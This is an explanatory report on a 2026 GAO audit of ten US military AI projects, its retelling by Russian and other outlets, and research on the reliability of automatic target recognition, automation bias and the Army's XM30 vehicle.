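# Ten US Military AI Projects Described by the Government Accountability Office in October 2026

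## What is the document, and which ten projects does it describe?

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits the US government for Congress, published a report on how the US Department of Defense tries to make its artificial intelligence safe, lawful and trustworthy. The department, better known as the Pentagon and also called the Department of War by the present administration, had by then counted several hundred uses of AI. GAO asked about ten of them. Among the ten are sensors that would let an Army fighting vehicle find enemy drones, software that recognizes targets for uncrewed craft at sea, and AI agents for Marines and for cyber operators. (An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out several steps toward a goal, using tools and data.)

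The list reached a wider audience six weeks later, on November 26, when the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published *Пентагон хочет внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские дроны* (2026), a short item whose headline means "The Pentagon wants to introduce AI into armored vehicles and sea drones". The agency credited a GAO report that it had studied, and translated GAO's name as that of Russia's own audit body, the Accounts Chamber. About half an hour later, Sputnik, which belongs to the same state media group, published a Chinese version, *五角大楼希望将人工智能引入到装甲装备和海上无人艇当中* (2026). The Azerbaijani outlet APA published an English version the same day, *Pentagon plans to integrate artificial intelligence into armored vehicles and naval drones* (2026). Both outlets credited GAO.

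*Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники* (2026), from the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty (AiF), attributes the projects more loosely than RIA did. RIA had written that the auditors' report considers ten illustrative projects. AiF's summary line uses the same Russian verb (*рассматривать*, to examine or consider) but makes the American military its subject. Anyone who reads that line alone will think the ten projects are proposals under review at the Pentagon.

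GAO wrote the report after auditing the Pentagon. Pentagon offices answered a questionnaire, and at the end of the audit the Pentagon sent an email agreeing with GAO's two recommendations. According to RIA Novosti, US intelligence services already use AI to search satellite images, so at least one of the ten projects is more than a plan.

### The auditor and its assignment

GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* describes the office as the audit, evaluation and investigative arm of Congress, nicknamed the "congressional watchdog". GAO examines how the government spends taxpayers' money and advises lawmakers and the heads of agencies. Its *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to NASA, adds that it is independent and non-partisan. The Pentagon therefore has no say over what GAO concludes. GAO makes recommendations but cannot order the Pentagon to follow them.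 It keeps a public record of which recommendations an agency has carried out, and can suggest that Congress step in where an agency has not acted.

The report behind the news appears to be GAO's *Artificial Intelligence: Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (GAO-27-107837), dated October 14, 2026. GAO wrote it in response to a provision in Senate Report 118-188, which accompanied a bill for the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the yearly law that sets military policy and authorizes military spending. The provision required GAO to review, among other things, how the Department of Defense (DOD) implements and oversees its guidance on responsible AI.

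According to GAO, "responsible AI" is the Pentagon's term for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The approach is also meant to speed up adoption, because people adopt a system sooner when they trust it. GAO set out to learn whether the Pentagon does what this approach requires, and it uses the ten projects as evidence.

American coverage in October emphasized oversight, as the auditors had. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) led with the office in charge of responsible AI, which had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. Five weeks later, RIA wrote about the hardware and left out the oversight findings. Both are legitimate uses of the report, but someone who read only the November stories would be unlikely to realize that it is mainly about oversight.

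### Why the match is probable

RIA gave its readers no title, number or date for the report, so the identification has to rest on the contents. The number ten is the first point of agreement. GAO also names two kinds of technology among the use cases it examined, automatic target recognition and agentic AI, and RIA describes both. (Automatic target recognition, or ATR, is software that finds objects of military interest in sensor data and says what they are; "agentic AI" is AI that works through agents.)

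The list of organizations is better evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post from the day after publication, names all ten that GAO surveyed:

- the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps;
- the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery;
- the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction;
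- Special Operations Command and Cyber Command.

The blog post is an adequate source here because it simply lists the projects and links to the report the list comes from, though a blog would be a weak source for contested claims. The list includes all six organizations that RIA Novosti names as project owners: the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Space Force, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. RIA also mentions "intelligence structures", and the list includes two intelligence agencies.

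Another GAO report is unlikely to describe ten military AI projects with the same owners and the same two technologies. The identification is still tentative, because it rests on matching numbers, names and types of technology. Comparing RIA's description of each project with the details in appendix I of GAO's report would settle the question.

### How GAO gathered its ten cases

Everything GAO counts in the report is either a component or a use case. A component is a military service, command or agency within the Department of Defense. A use case is a specific task or situation in which an organization uses AI. GAO's example of a use case is Maven, a Pentagon project begun in 2017, in which software finds and identifies objects in images and video so that analysts know where to look. A use case can be a large program or a small tool, and one piece of software can serve several use cases.

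GAO surveyed ten components about one selected use case each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, and the case summaries are current through March 2026. GAO's full audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026.

Because of these dates, the November stories are a limited guide to the present. RIA's information about who is testing or developing what was at least eight months old when it was published. The answers about safeguards are older still and predate a change in Pentagon policy. The components filled in their questionnaires about half a year before January 2026, when the Pentagon issued a new AI strategy. GAO describes the strategy as putting the department on a wartime footing and calling for an "AI first" force.

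Officials of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office that leads its adoption of AI, told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. The ten projects would make up less than 3 percent of that total. Their true share is probably smaller, because the officials were still collecting information and expected the real total to be higher, EconoTimes reports.

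Figures from other federal agencies give some reason to believe them. Those agencies have to submit inventories of their AI use cases, but the Pentagon is exempt. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an earlier audit of generative AI in the federal government, found 1,110 AI use cases for 2024 in the inventories of 11 selected agencies, up from 571 the year before. Agencies may define a use case differently, so the 1,110 is not directly comparable with the Pentagon's 378. Even so, 378 looks low for such a large organization that has made AI a centerpiece of its strategy.

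GAO calls its survey "nongeneralizable", an auditor's term for a sample whose results nobody should project onto the whole. The term applies here for two reasons, and the more obvious is the sample's size. Four of the ten respondents said that no requirements for their project matched the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. If GAO had drawn its ten cases at random from a large population, that result would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, with a true share anywhere between about 12 and about 74 percent, which is close to knowing nothing about the department as a whole.

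How the cases were selected matters more. GAO worked with selected components and one selected case from each, so even that wide range overstates how reliable the numbers are. A component's one case may be its best-documented project, its most advanced, or the one whose staff had time to answer. The design also gives the Defense Threat Reduction Agency the same weight as the Army, regardless of how many AI projects each has. The survey can still show that a problem occurs, though not how often. If four project offices report no matching requirements, at least four such projects existed, and an auditor can reasonably ask why.

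### The ten projects

The table below lists all ten components. The tasks and stages come from RIA Novosti's Russian text, so the wording is not GAO's. RIA gave seven descriptions for the ten projects.

| Component | Task | Stage, according to RIA |
|---|---|---|
| Army | AI sensors on the XM30, the infantry fighting vehicle in development to replace the Bradley, find and track enemy drones in real time | Planned |
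| Navy | Automatic target recognition on uncrewed sea vehicles, together with partners | Being introduced |
| Special Operations Command | CHAOS, a system for making air and sea drones from different makers work together autonomously | In development |
| Marine Corps | A network of AI agents helps battalions and smaller units make decisions when they have no link to higher command | In testing |
| Cyber Command | AI agents for cyber operations, developed with Johns Hopkins University; the system brings data from different sources into one interface built on a large language model | In development |
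| Space Force | AI picks out potential threats in orbit, including disguised weapons among ordinary debris | Being introduced |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Probably the automatic search for military objects in satellite images and video, which RIA credits to unnamed "intelligence structures" | In use |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | No separate description in RIA | Not given |
| Air Force | No description in RIA | Not given |
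| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | No description in RIA | Not given |

CHAOS stands for Collaborative Heterogeneous Autonomy Operations Software, according to a notice to industry quoted by DefenseScoop, a news site on military technology. "Heterogeneous" refers to the mix of drone types that the software has to coordinate.

The row for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency involves a guess. RIA's one sentence on intelligence uses the plural, so it may describe a project of either agency or combine two projects. The geospatial agency is the more likely owner because it specializes in satellite imagery.

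The third column is also somewhat uncertain. The Russian verb that RIA used for the Navy and the Space Force, *внедрять*, means to introduce or put into practice, and it can mean either a first trial on one boat or a fleet-wide installation. According to Sputnik's Chinese text, the Navy is still developing its target recognition. That text also includes a sentence, missing from RIA's version, that cites GAO as saying some of the systems remain in development.

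RIA and Sputnik describe the Marine Corps project differently. RIA says the Marines are testing AI agents that help a cut-off unit make decisions, while Sputnik's Chinese text says the Marine Corps is using AI to make tactical decisions without orders from above. A reader could easily take Sputnik's sentence to mean that software already makes these decisions in the field. Both outlets worked from GAO's report, so at least one paraphrased it loosely. The table follows RIA's description because it is longer and more specific, but neither description can replace GAO's own wording.

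### Is target recognition the military's "main priority"?

Besides describing the ten projects, RIA Novosti states that automatic target recognition has become the military's main priority. It makes this claim directly after the sentence that introduces the projects, without quotation marks or attribution to GAO.

Within an hour, Колиниченко (2026) had stated the claim more strongly in *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские дроны*, a retelling for the Russian news site Vesti, writing that target recognition "is named" as a priority. The new verb implies that somebody named it, and since the previous sentence concerns the GAO report, a reader will assume it was GAO. Sputnik left the claim out.

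GAO's summary of the use cases does not support RIA's sentence about a main priority. The summary mentions automatic target recognition and agentic AI as examples "among others" and ranks neither above the other. The sentence seems to be RIA's impression of the ten cases.

That impression is understandable, since four or five of the seven projects RIA described involve target recognition or something close to it. The Navy's project is called target recognition, and searching satellite images for military objects is the same kind of task. The Army's drone-spotting sensors and the Space Force's search for disguised weapons are similar, because the software has to find an object in sensor data and work out whether it is a threat. According to Sputnik, CHAOS coordinates target recognition as well as autonomous operation. Only the agents for the Marines and Cyber Command clearly do something else.

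Earlier GAO work partly supports this. In an article about a GAO audit of the Pentagon's AI workforce that ended in December 2023, DefenseScoop quoted the auditors as identifying three main areas where the department wanted to use AI in combat: recognizing targets by analyzing intelligence and surveillance, recommending moves or weapons to operators on the battlefield, and making uncrewed systems more autonomous. RIA's seven projects fit these areas fairly well, with the Marines' agents in the second and CHAOS in the third. GAO lists target recognition first, but nothing in the passage indicates that the order is a ranking.

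Target recognition recurs in the ten cases and has long interested the Pentagon, but a survey with one case per component could not show that it is the main priority, even if all ten cases concerned targets. Five organizations that each report one target-recognition project may spend most of their AI money on logistics or paperwork. Evidence of a priority would have to come from budgets or from orders by the department's leadership. GAO does discuss one such order, the January 2026 strategy, which it says is meant to prioritize speed in developing AI across the whole department.

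## How does automatic target recognition work, and how reliable is it?

Many of the ten projects depend on accurate target-recognition software. Armed forces seldom publish test results for their own systems, so most of the public evidence comes from researchers who test similar software on collections of images. They find fairly consistently that the software does well on images that resemble the ones it learned from, and much worse when the terrain, the viewing angle, the camera or the target's appearance changes.

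### From the sensor to the screen

Every such system starts with a sensor. An ordinary camera records visible light, which gives detailed pictures by day but shows very little in darkness or fog. A thermal infrared camera records heat from objects, so it also works at night. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) point out in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* that a thermal image depends on things a photograph doesn't show, such as whether a vehicle's engine has been running. The temperature of the background matters too, and a truck that stands out against a cold road can almost disappear against a warm one.

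Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects along its path into an image of the ground, and it works at night and through cloud. The image looks little like a photograph to an untrained eye, because metal corners appear bright and the outline of a vehicle may be hard to make out. Sonar uses sound in the same way under water, where light and radio waves do not travel far.

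Software then finds the objects in the data and names them. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the radar branch of the field, divides the work into two stages. Detection picks out the places in a large scene where a target may be, and classification assigns each a category, such as "oil tanker". Many current programs do both in a single pass and output a box around each object, a label, and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1.

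That score is high when the image strongly matches the patterns the software has learned for a label. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten such labels are correct unless the developers have checked the scores against real outcomes and conditions have stayed the same since.

With video or repeated radar scans, the software can also track objects. It typically predicts an object's next position from its recent movement and treats a detection near that position as the same object. The resulting track gives the object's speed and heading, which a single image cannot provide.

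The final step is to send the alert to a person or a machine. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, describes an Army trial in which a small drone took off, flew to an area, searched it and reported the targets it had detected, all without further human control. The detections appeared on a map on the soldiers' Android devices. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* (2024) describes a design that shows alerts in a display worn in front of the soldier's eyes. The Army's drone can also use a detection itself, by following the target. The Army prefers the term "aided target recognition" because it stresses that the software assists a person. As of August 2025, the Army had not fielded the drone version.

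A label such as "tank" is a guess about what an object is. Even a correct label does not make an attack lawful, because that depends on other facts, including who is using the object, whether the crew is surrendering and how many civilians are nearby. The box and the label contain none of this, and a wrong label can lead a person who relies on it into an unlawful attack. Some systems give even less information. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that grouped cars and tanks together as "vehicle", and noted that a human operator would have to judge the threat. In the Army trial, soldiers made that choice, and a squad leader who tried the system liked being able to choose which detection "to nominate and call for engagement".

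### Learning from labeled images

Most modern ATR software is a neural network, a program containing millions of adjustable numbers. To train one, people draw a box around each vehicle in a collection of images and label its type. A computer then runs the images through the network, compares each output with the human label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of repetitions, the outputs mostly match the labels, and the developers test the network on images held back from training.

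Training reinforces any pattern that separates the labels, including the grass a vehicle is standing on, so the network may not rely on the vehicle itself. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured how much networks rely on the background. The first test reproduced a known result on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been the field's standard benchmark for more than 25 years. Networks now score about 99 percent on it. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. The network still identified the right vehicle in 73.3 percent of the test images, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

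This happens because the training and test images share the same ground clutter. Specialists had known about this flaw in MSTAR since 2004. To see whether a newer collection had it too, Shaya repeated the test on ATRNet-STAR, a much larger set from 2025 with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scenery. With the vehicles erased, the network still scored 63.3 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. Given only the vehicles, it scored 87.3 percent, so networks can learn to recognize vehicles, but a high score on a familiar test set does not prove that they have.

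Such shortcuts are harder to avoid because military images are scarce and often secret. Developers usually take a network already trained on large collections of civilian photographs and refine it on a small military set, sometimes with only a few dozen pictures of each vehicle.

### How a good detector can be wrong two times out of three

Three measures describe how well a detector works:

- The detection rate is the share of real targets that the software flags.
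- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that it flags by mistake.
- Precision is the share of its alerts that are right.

A detector can do very well on the first two measures and still have poor precision. Suppose that a drone films 10,000 objects, of which 50 are military vehicles, and that the software has a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It flags about 47 of the 50 military vehicles. It also flags 1 percent of the 9,950 harmless objects, which comes to about 100. Of roughly 147 alerts, 47 are right:

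precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts = 47 ÷ 147 ≈ 32 percent

About a third of the alerts are right, even though the software misjudges only about one object in a hundred, because targets are rare. If 500 of the 10,000 objects were military vehicles, the same software would produce 475 correct alerts and 95 false ones, and its precision would be 83 percent. If only five were, fewer than one alert in twenty would be right. The same software can therefore perform well against an armored column but produce mostly false alarms in a city where enemy vehicles are rare.

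The user can reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold, the confidence score above which the software issues an alert, but the software will then miss more targets. The table continues the example with invented but plausible figures.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Military vehicles missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 5% | 1 | 498 | 9% |
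| Medium | 95% | 1% | about 3 | 100 | 32% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 80% |

No row is best for every purpose. A missed sea mine can sink a ship, while a false alarm takes up some of an operator's time. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), a study of mine detection in sonar images, accordingly describes ATR systems as designed to miss as little as possible and to accept more false alarms in return. Where an alert leads quickly to an attack, a false alarm may kill civilians, so a high threshold makes more sense. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both takes a better sensor, better training or a second source of information.

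Research papers often condense this trade-off into a single score, mean average precision (mAP). Researchers lower the threshold step by step, record the precision as the software finds more of the targets, and average the results over the whole range and all object types. A detection counts as correct only if the software's box overlaps well enough with the box a person drew. The score runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean that the software found 60 percent of the vehicles. The score is most useful for comparing the same software under different conditions.

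### New ground, new angles and new cameras

In Shaya's results, the network was much less accurate in scenes it had not been trained on. It learned from 19,584 radar images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil. On images from those two scenes that were not used in training, it correctly identified which of 40 vehicle types was shown 96.8 percent of the time. On 77,791 images from a factory site, a built-up area and woodland, its accuracy was 22.8 percent.

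The background explains part of the fall. When Shaya removed it from both the training and the test images, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 percent, so the background had been misleading the network. But this recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost. Most of the loss must come from changes in how the vehicles appear, for example because trees and walls hide parts of them or alter the echoes. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the image collection, reported the same weakness and found no good remedy for changes of scene or angle. Using a network already trained on about 180,000 other radar images did not help in Shaya's test either. That network scored 16.8 percent in the new scenes.

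These figures do not apply directly to military systems. Telling 40 civilian models apart is harder than telling a tank from a car, and a program that confuses two kinds of truck may still be good enough for many purposes. The size of the drop carries over better, because a laboratory that tested only on the familiar scenes would have reported almost 97 percent.

Viewing angle matters nearly as much. A radar on a high-flying aircraft views a target from steeply above, while one that is low or far away views it at a shallow angle. Shaya trained networks at some angles and tested them at others, keeping the number of training images constant. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent when it was 30 degrees away, and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away.

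Shaya also gave the network images at the test angle for all but a few vehicle types. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the excluded types was 9.0 percent, down from 22.4 percent when no type had images at that angle. The software mostly mistook these vehicles for types that did have images at that angle. An army that keeps adding pictures of common vehicles to its library could therefore get worse at recognizing rare or new ones.

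A detector for infrared images also did worse on unfamiliar footage. Eker and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch defense research organization, trained it on three public collections of infrared drone footage. Its task was easier than Shaya's because it only had to find vehicles, not name their type. It scored 63.3 mAP on new images from the same three collections, 50.8 on a fourth collection with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on a fifth filmed from a height of only 5 to 20 meters.

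The researchers recovered much of the drop in scores by adding real infrared images from the new collections to the training, which raised the scores to 67.5 and 52.3. When they used AI to turn ordinary color photographs of the new places into imitation infrared images, the scores reached only about 60 and 41. Both methods require someone to have pictures of the new place before the software is needed there, which is manageable for a peacetime exercise but may be difficult in the first week of a war.

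Even a change in the make of camera can make recognition software perform worse. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compared collections of thermal images of drones. On images from one camera, software trained on that camera's images scored 0.690 on a scale from 0 to 1, while software trained on another camera's images scored 0.459. When the two cameras were swapped, there was almost no loss, so the effect of a new sensor is hard to predict without testing it.

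The evidence on weather is weaker, although it comes from the most realistic footage. Liezenga and colleagues, from European research institutes and arms companies, filmed people and vehicles, including T-72 tanks and armored personnel carriers, in snow in Norway and in partly rainy conditions in France. They ran eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 frames. The footage is not public, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it. The best detector scored 29.3 out of 100. For small objects filmed from the air, no detector reached 10 on a stricter version of the scale.

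Several things make the result look worse than it is. Some boxes overlapped poorly with the correct ones only because the software had left out the gun barrel, which would hardly matter to a soldier. None of the detectors had been trained on military images. The group also filmed all its ground-level footage in Norway and its aerial footage in France, and it broke the scores down by viewpoint and object size but not by weather, so it is unclear from the scores how much of the trouble came from snow or rain. The test does establish that a military cannot expect an off-the-shelf civilian detector to work. Further training on civilian drone footage raised the best model's score on aerial images from 18.7 to 25.8 but lowered it on ground-level images from 29.7 to 21.9.

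*SULAND v2* (2026) tested detectors for landmines lying on the surface. The ranking of the detectors changed between familiar and unfamiliar terrain, and larger models did not consistently hold up better than smaller ones. A buyer who picks the detector that did best on familiar terrain may therefore get the wrong one for unfamiliar terrain.

### Camouflage and disguise

Weather and terrain can make targets harder to recognize, and enemies also hide them deliberately with camouflage. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of camouflage in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types, and tested it on seven of those types, including the Leopard 2, M1A2 and T-90 tanks. The detector's mean average precision (mAP) was 86.6 on 190 pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles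 and 56.8 on 303 pictures of camouflaged ones.

Branches and leaves reduced the detector's performance the most, followed by nets. Both break up a vehicle's outline. Multi-spectral camouflage, which aims to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, had less effect, probably because it changes the surface but leaves the shape visible. Most of the pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, in which a person could see the vehicle clearly, and the detector mainly had trouble telling similar types apart. At long range, where the task is to detect whether a vehicle is there at all, camouflage may well reduce performance more and in a different way.

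The researchers also tried using an AI image editor to add artificial branches and nets to some of the training pictures. The score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, with no loss on uncamouflaged ones. Simply drawing black bars across the pictures raised the camouflaged score to 62.6, so a good part of the benefit comes from training on partly hidden vehicles. Developers can evidently prepare for camouflage that they anticipate, but the test does not cover types that nobody thought of.

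Attackers can try to make a weapon look harmless as well as hide it. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied uncrewed attack boats that approach a target protected by cameras and radar. A pattern computed to confuse the recognition software and placed on the hull prevented detection in up to 29 percent of attempts, but never led the software to classify the boat as harmless. Physically disguising the boat as an ordinary one was more effective, and could get past both the camera and a radar check that only confirms that a boat is there. The camera software may be working correctly when this happens, because the boat does look like a pleasure craft.

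The proposed defense relies on a boat's track rather than its image. Reifschneider combined recorded movements of real harmless ships with simulated attack runs to test a check on how fast a boat closes in on the protected site. The check flagged 94 to 95 percent of simulated attackers that were disguised as recreational craft and approached in a straight line at 15 to 20 knots. A check that used the boat's track but not its position relative to the site flagged 12 percent. Together, the two checks falsely flagged 4.9 percent of harmless traffic overall and 12.3 percent of recreational traffic. If that rate applies boat by boat, a thousand pleasure boats would set off about 120 false alarms. An attacker who knew about the check could try a slower or less direct approach, though this would give the defenders more time.

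### The case that the software reduces error and workload

A detector with these weaknesses may still be better than a tired person with too much to watch. According to Lafontaine, soldiers who use small drones today must monitor the video feed themselves for long periods. The Army hopes recognition software will reduce fatigue and allow faster and more accurate decisions, but the article reports no measurements of whether the trial achieved this.

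An experiment on overload supports the reasoning. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), participants used a decision tree to classify objects as hostile or not in 24 two-minute rounds. Their results fitted fairly well a simple model in which a person needs about 12 seconds per object, gives proper attention to up to ten objects per round, and effectively labels the rest at random. With 20 objects, half of the labels would be random, so even mediocre software would improve the overall result if it classified the objects that nobody had time for.

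*A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) reports that people in a simulated drone rescue task rated their work as less demanding when an AI assistant helped them. This is modest evidence for military use, because the task was civilian and the ratings measured how hard the work felt, not how well people did it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites research on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which 20 people using Maven achieved targeting performance comparable to that of a cell in the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Much else in communications and computing had changed since the Iraq war, so recognition software cannot explain the whole reduction in staff.

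People can also wrongly reject a machine's correct identification. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

Fatigue is another reason to want automated help, and the US Navy has tested such help on its own personnel. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), service members searched sonar images of the sea floor for dangerous objects while staying awake for more than 24 hours. The analysis covers 36 people, all formally trained in the task. They did one session without help while still alert and three with software that highlighted possible targets. Like a real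 system, the software missed some targets and highlighted some harmless objects. With the highlighting, detection accuracy held steady as the participants grew more tired.

This does not prove that the software helped, because no session tested tired people without the highlighting, and their accuracy might have held steady anyway. As the hours passed, the participants' confidence in their answers also became a poorer guide to whether the answers were right. The Navy uses such confidence ratings when it decides what to send to confirm or neutralize a threat.

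### The case that operators trust it too much

Automation bias is psychologists' term for relying too much on a machine's output. It can lead a person to act on a wrong alert, or to fail to act because no alert came. Highlighting targets can encourage the second error, because a person who has found the highlighted object may stop searching and overlook another that the software missed.

Smith and colleagues describe the opposite failure, a "cry wolf" effect in which people who have to check many false alarms begin to ignore the alerts altogether. A threshold set low to avoid missing targets can therefore lead people to miss more of them. This could easily happen in the worked example above, where two in three alerts were false even though most buyers would consider the software good.

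The most direct evidence on soldiers comes from Kahn and colleagues. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at pictures of aircraft for a few seconds and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

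In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0 percent. These figures include trials in which the advice was correct, where this mistake was impossible. For trials with wrong advice only, the rates estimated with the study's statistical model are about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. The cadets' rate is encouragingly low, but still high enough to matter if the answer leads to an attack.

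The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than overtrust. That figure is doubtful because only about half of the trials contained correct advice, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. It probably includes many cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. The study acknowledges that its measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

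Cadets changed their answers more often when they had read that their adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of trials) than when they had read that it was still in development (4.6 percent). It made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain this good judgment, but they did not test that explanation, and the cadets also knew more about AI than the public sample did. The cadets were volunteers looking at still pictures, with no lives at stake.

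People may also be unable to tell when a machine is misleading them. In an earlier US Army study of augmented-reality displays, Monfort, a research psychologist, found that display errors strongly affected how well participants spotted and identified targets, but had smaller effects on how much they trusted the display or how hard they felt they were working. Soldiers' satisfaction with such a system is therefore poor evidence that it helps them.

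A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Together with the results on new terrain, this suggests that a unit could learn to rely on the software while training on a familiar range, where the software is nearly always right, and then deploy to a place where it is right far less often. The screen might not show the difference. Training individual soldiers to be skeptical would help, but Kahn and colleagues warn that it would not be enough if standing procedures called for more trust in the software than its accuracy warrants.

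## What would AI sensors do on the Army's XM30 fighting vehicle?

According to RIA Novosti, the AI sensors planned for the Army's XM30 would find and track enemy drones so that soldiers can respond sooner. Drones are difficult targets for recognition software because they are small and fast and often fly close to the ground. The reported purpose is to defend against drones, not to let the vehicle drive itself or pick targets for its own gun.

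### Two prototypes and an unsettled program

An infantry fighting vehicle carries soldiers into battle and supports them with its gun after they get out. The Army's current one, the M2 Bradley, entered service in 1981. After many upgrades, it has almost no capacity left for new electronics, armor or defensive systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's XM-30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers.

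The XM30 is to have a 50mm gun in place of the Bradley's 25mm one. The Army also wants it to launch loitering munitions, small drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. The design calls for a crew of two, one fewer than the Bradley's, and room for six infantry soldiers. A commander can also have the vehicle operated remotely with nobody aboard. A hybrid-electric drive would let the vehicle move and keep watch quietly. It would also power equipment such as counter-drone defenses. These features make the vehicle heavy, at about 55 tons compared with 33 for an older version of the Bradley (Breaking Defense, 2026).

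Two companies are competing to build the XM30. General Dynamics Land Systems offers the Wolf, and American Rheinmetall offers a variant of the German-designed Lynx (Trevithick 2026, *This Is Our First Look At The Wolf Armored Fighting Vehicle*). In 2023 the Army awarded them contracts worth about $1.6 billion in total for detailed design and prototypes. Both delivered their first prototypes around the start of September 2026. By mid-October, vehicles were at Aberdeen Proving Ground and Fort Hood (Tegler 2026, *Test Plans Change, Small Distinctions Emerge Between XM30 Bradley Replacement Prototypes*). By then, soldiers had begun using the Lynx (Ceder 2026, *The Lynx XM30 is making its case*).

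DefenseScoop (2026) reports that two platoons of the 1st Cavalry Division are due to take XM30s to the National Training Center in California in spring 2027. The Army expects to choose one company by about June. It has asked Congress for $547 million in fiscal year 2027 for 19 vehicles, or nearly $29 million each, though early vehicles usually cost far more than later ones. Army Recognition's *US Army to receive first XM30 infantry vehicle prototype from General Dynamics* values the program at about $45 billion.

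Those plans could still change. In February 2026 Army leaders reportedly declined to sign the papers to complete the XM30's move into formal development, because they wanted to keep the option of reworking it. The Army also asked industry for ideas on tracked combat vehicles that companies could design and build quickly. One former defense official told Breaking Defense that the XM30 had got further than any of its five predecessors, and worried that the Army would waste that progress. The two leaders behind the February decision have since left or reportedly resigned, and the Congressional Research Service notes that their successors may want something different.

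Software is a more immediate problem. As of January, the XM30's software had made between 26 and 50 percent of the progress needed to meet current requirements, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July. A government-provided online development environment unexpectedly became unavailable in 2025, and the contractors were moving their work into its replacement slowly. GAO warned that they might not finish the software in time for testing. It also listed two of the vehicle's 16 critical technologies, the high-voltage batteries and a starter motor generator, as immature. Any counter-drone equipment would presumably depend on the same electrical system.

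### Why a cheap drone threatens a 55-ton vehicle

Designers put a fighting vehicle's thickest armor at the front, where they expect enemy guns to hit. A first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers using live video from its camera, can fly around that armor and strike the roof, the engine deck or an open hatch. The drone may cost less than a thousand dollars and carry the same kind of armor-piercing charge as a shoulder-fired rocket.

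*Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025), from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, estimates that small battlefield drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian systems. It also estimates that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, and that most of those that hit an armored vehicle failed to destroy it. The figures date from early 2025, and both sides have since changed their drones and defenses.

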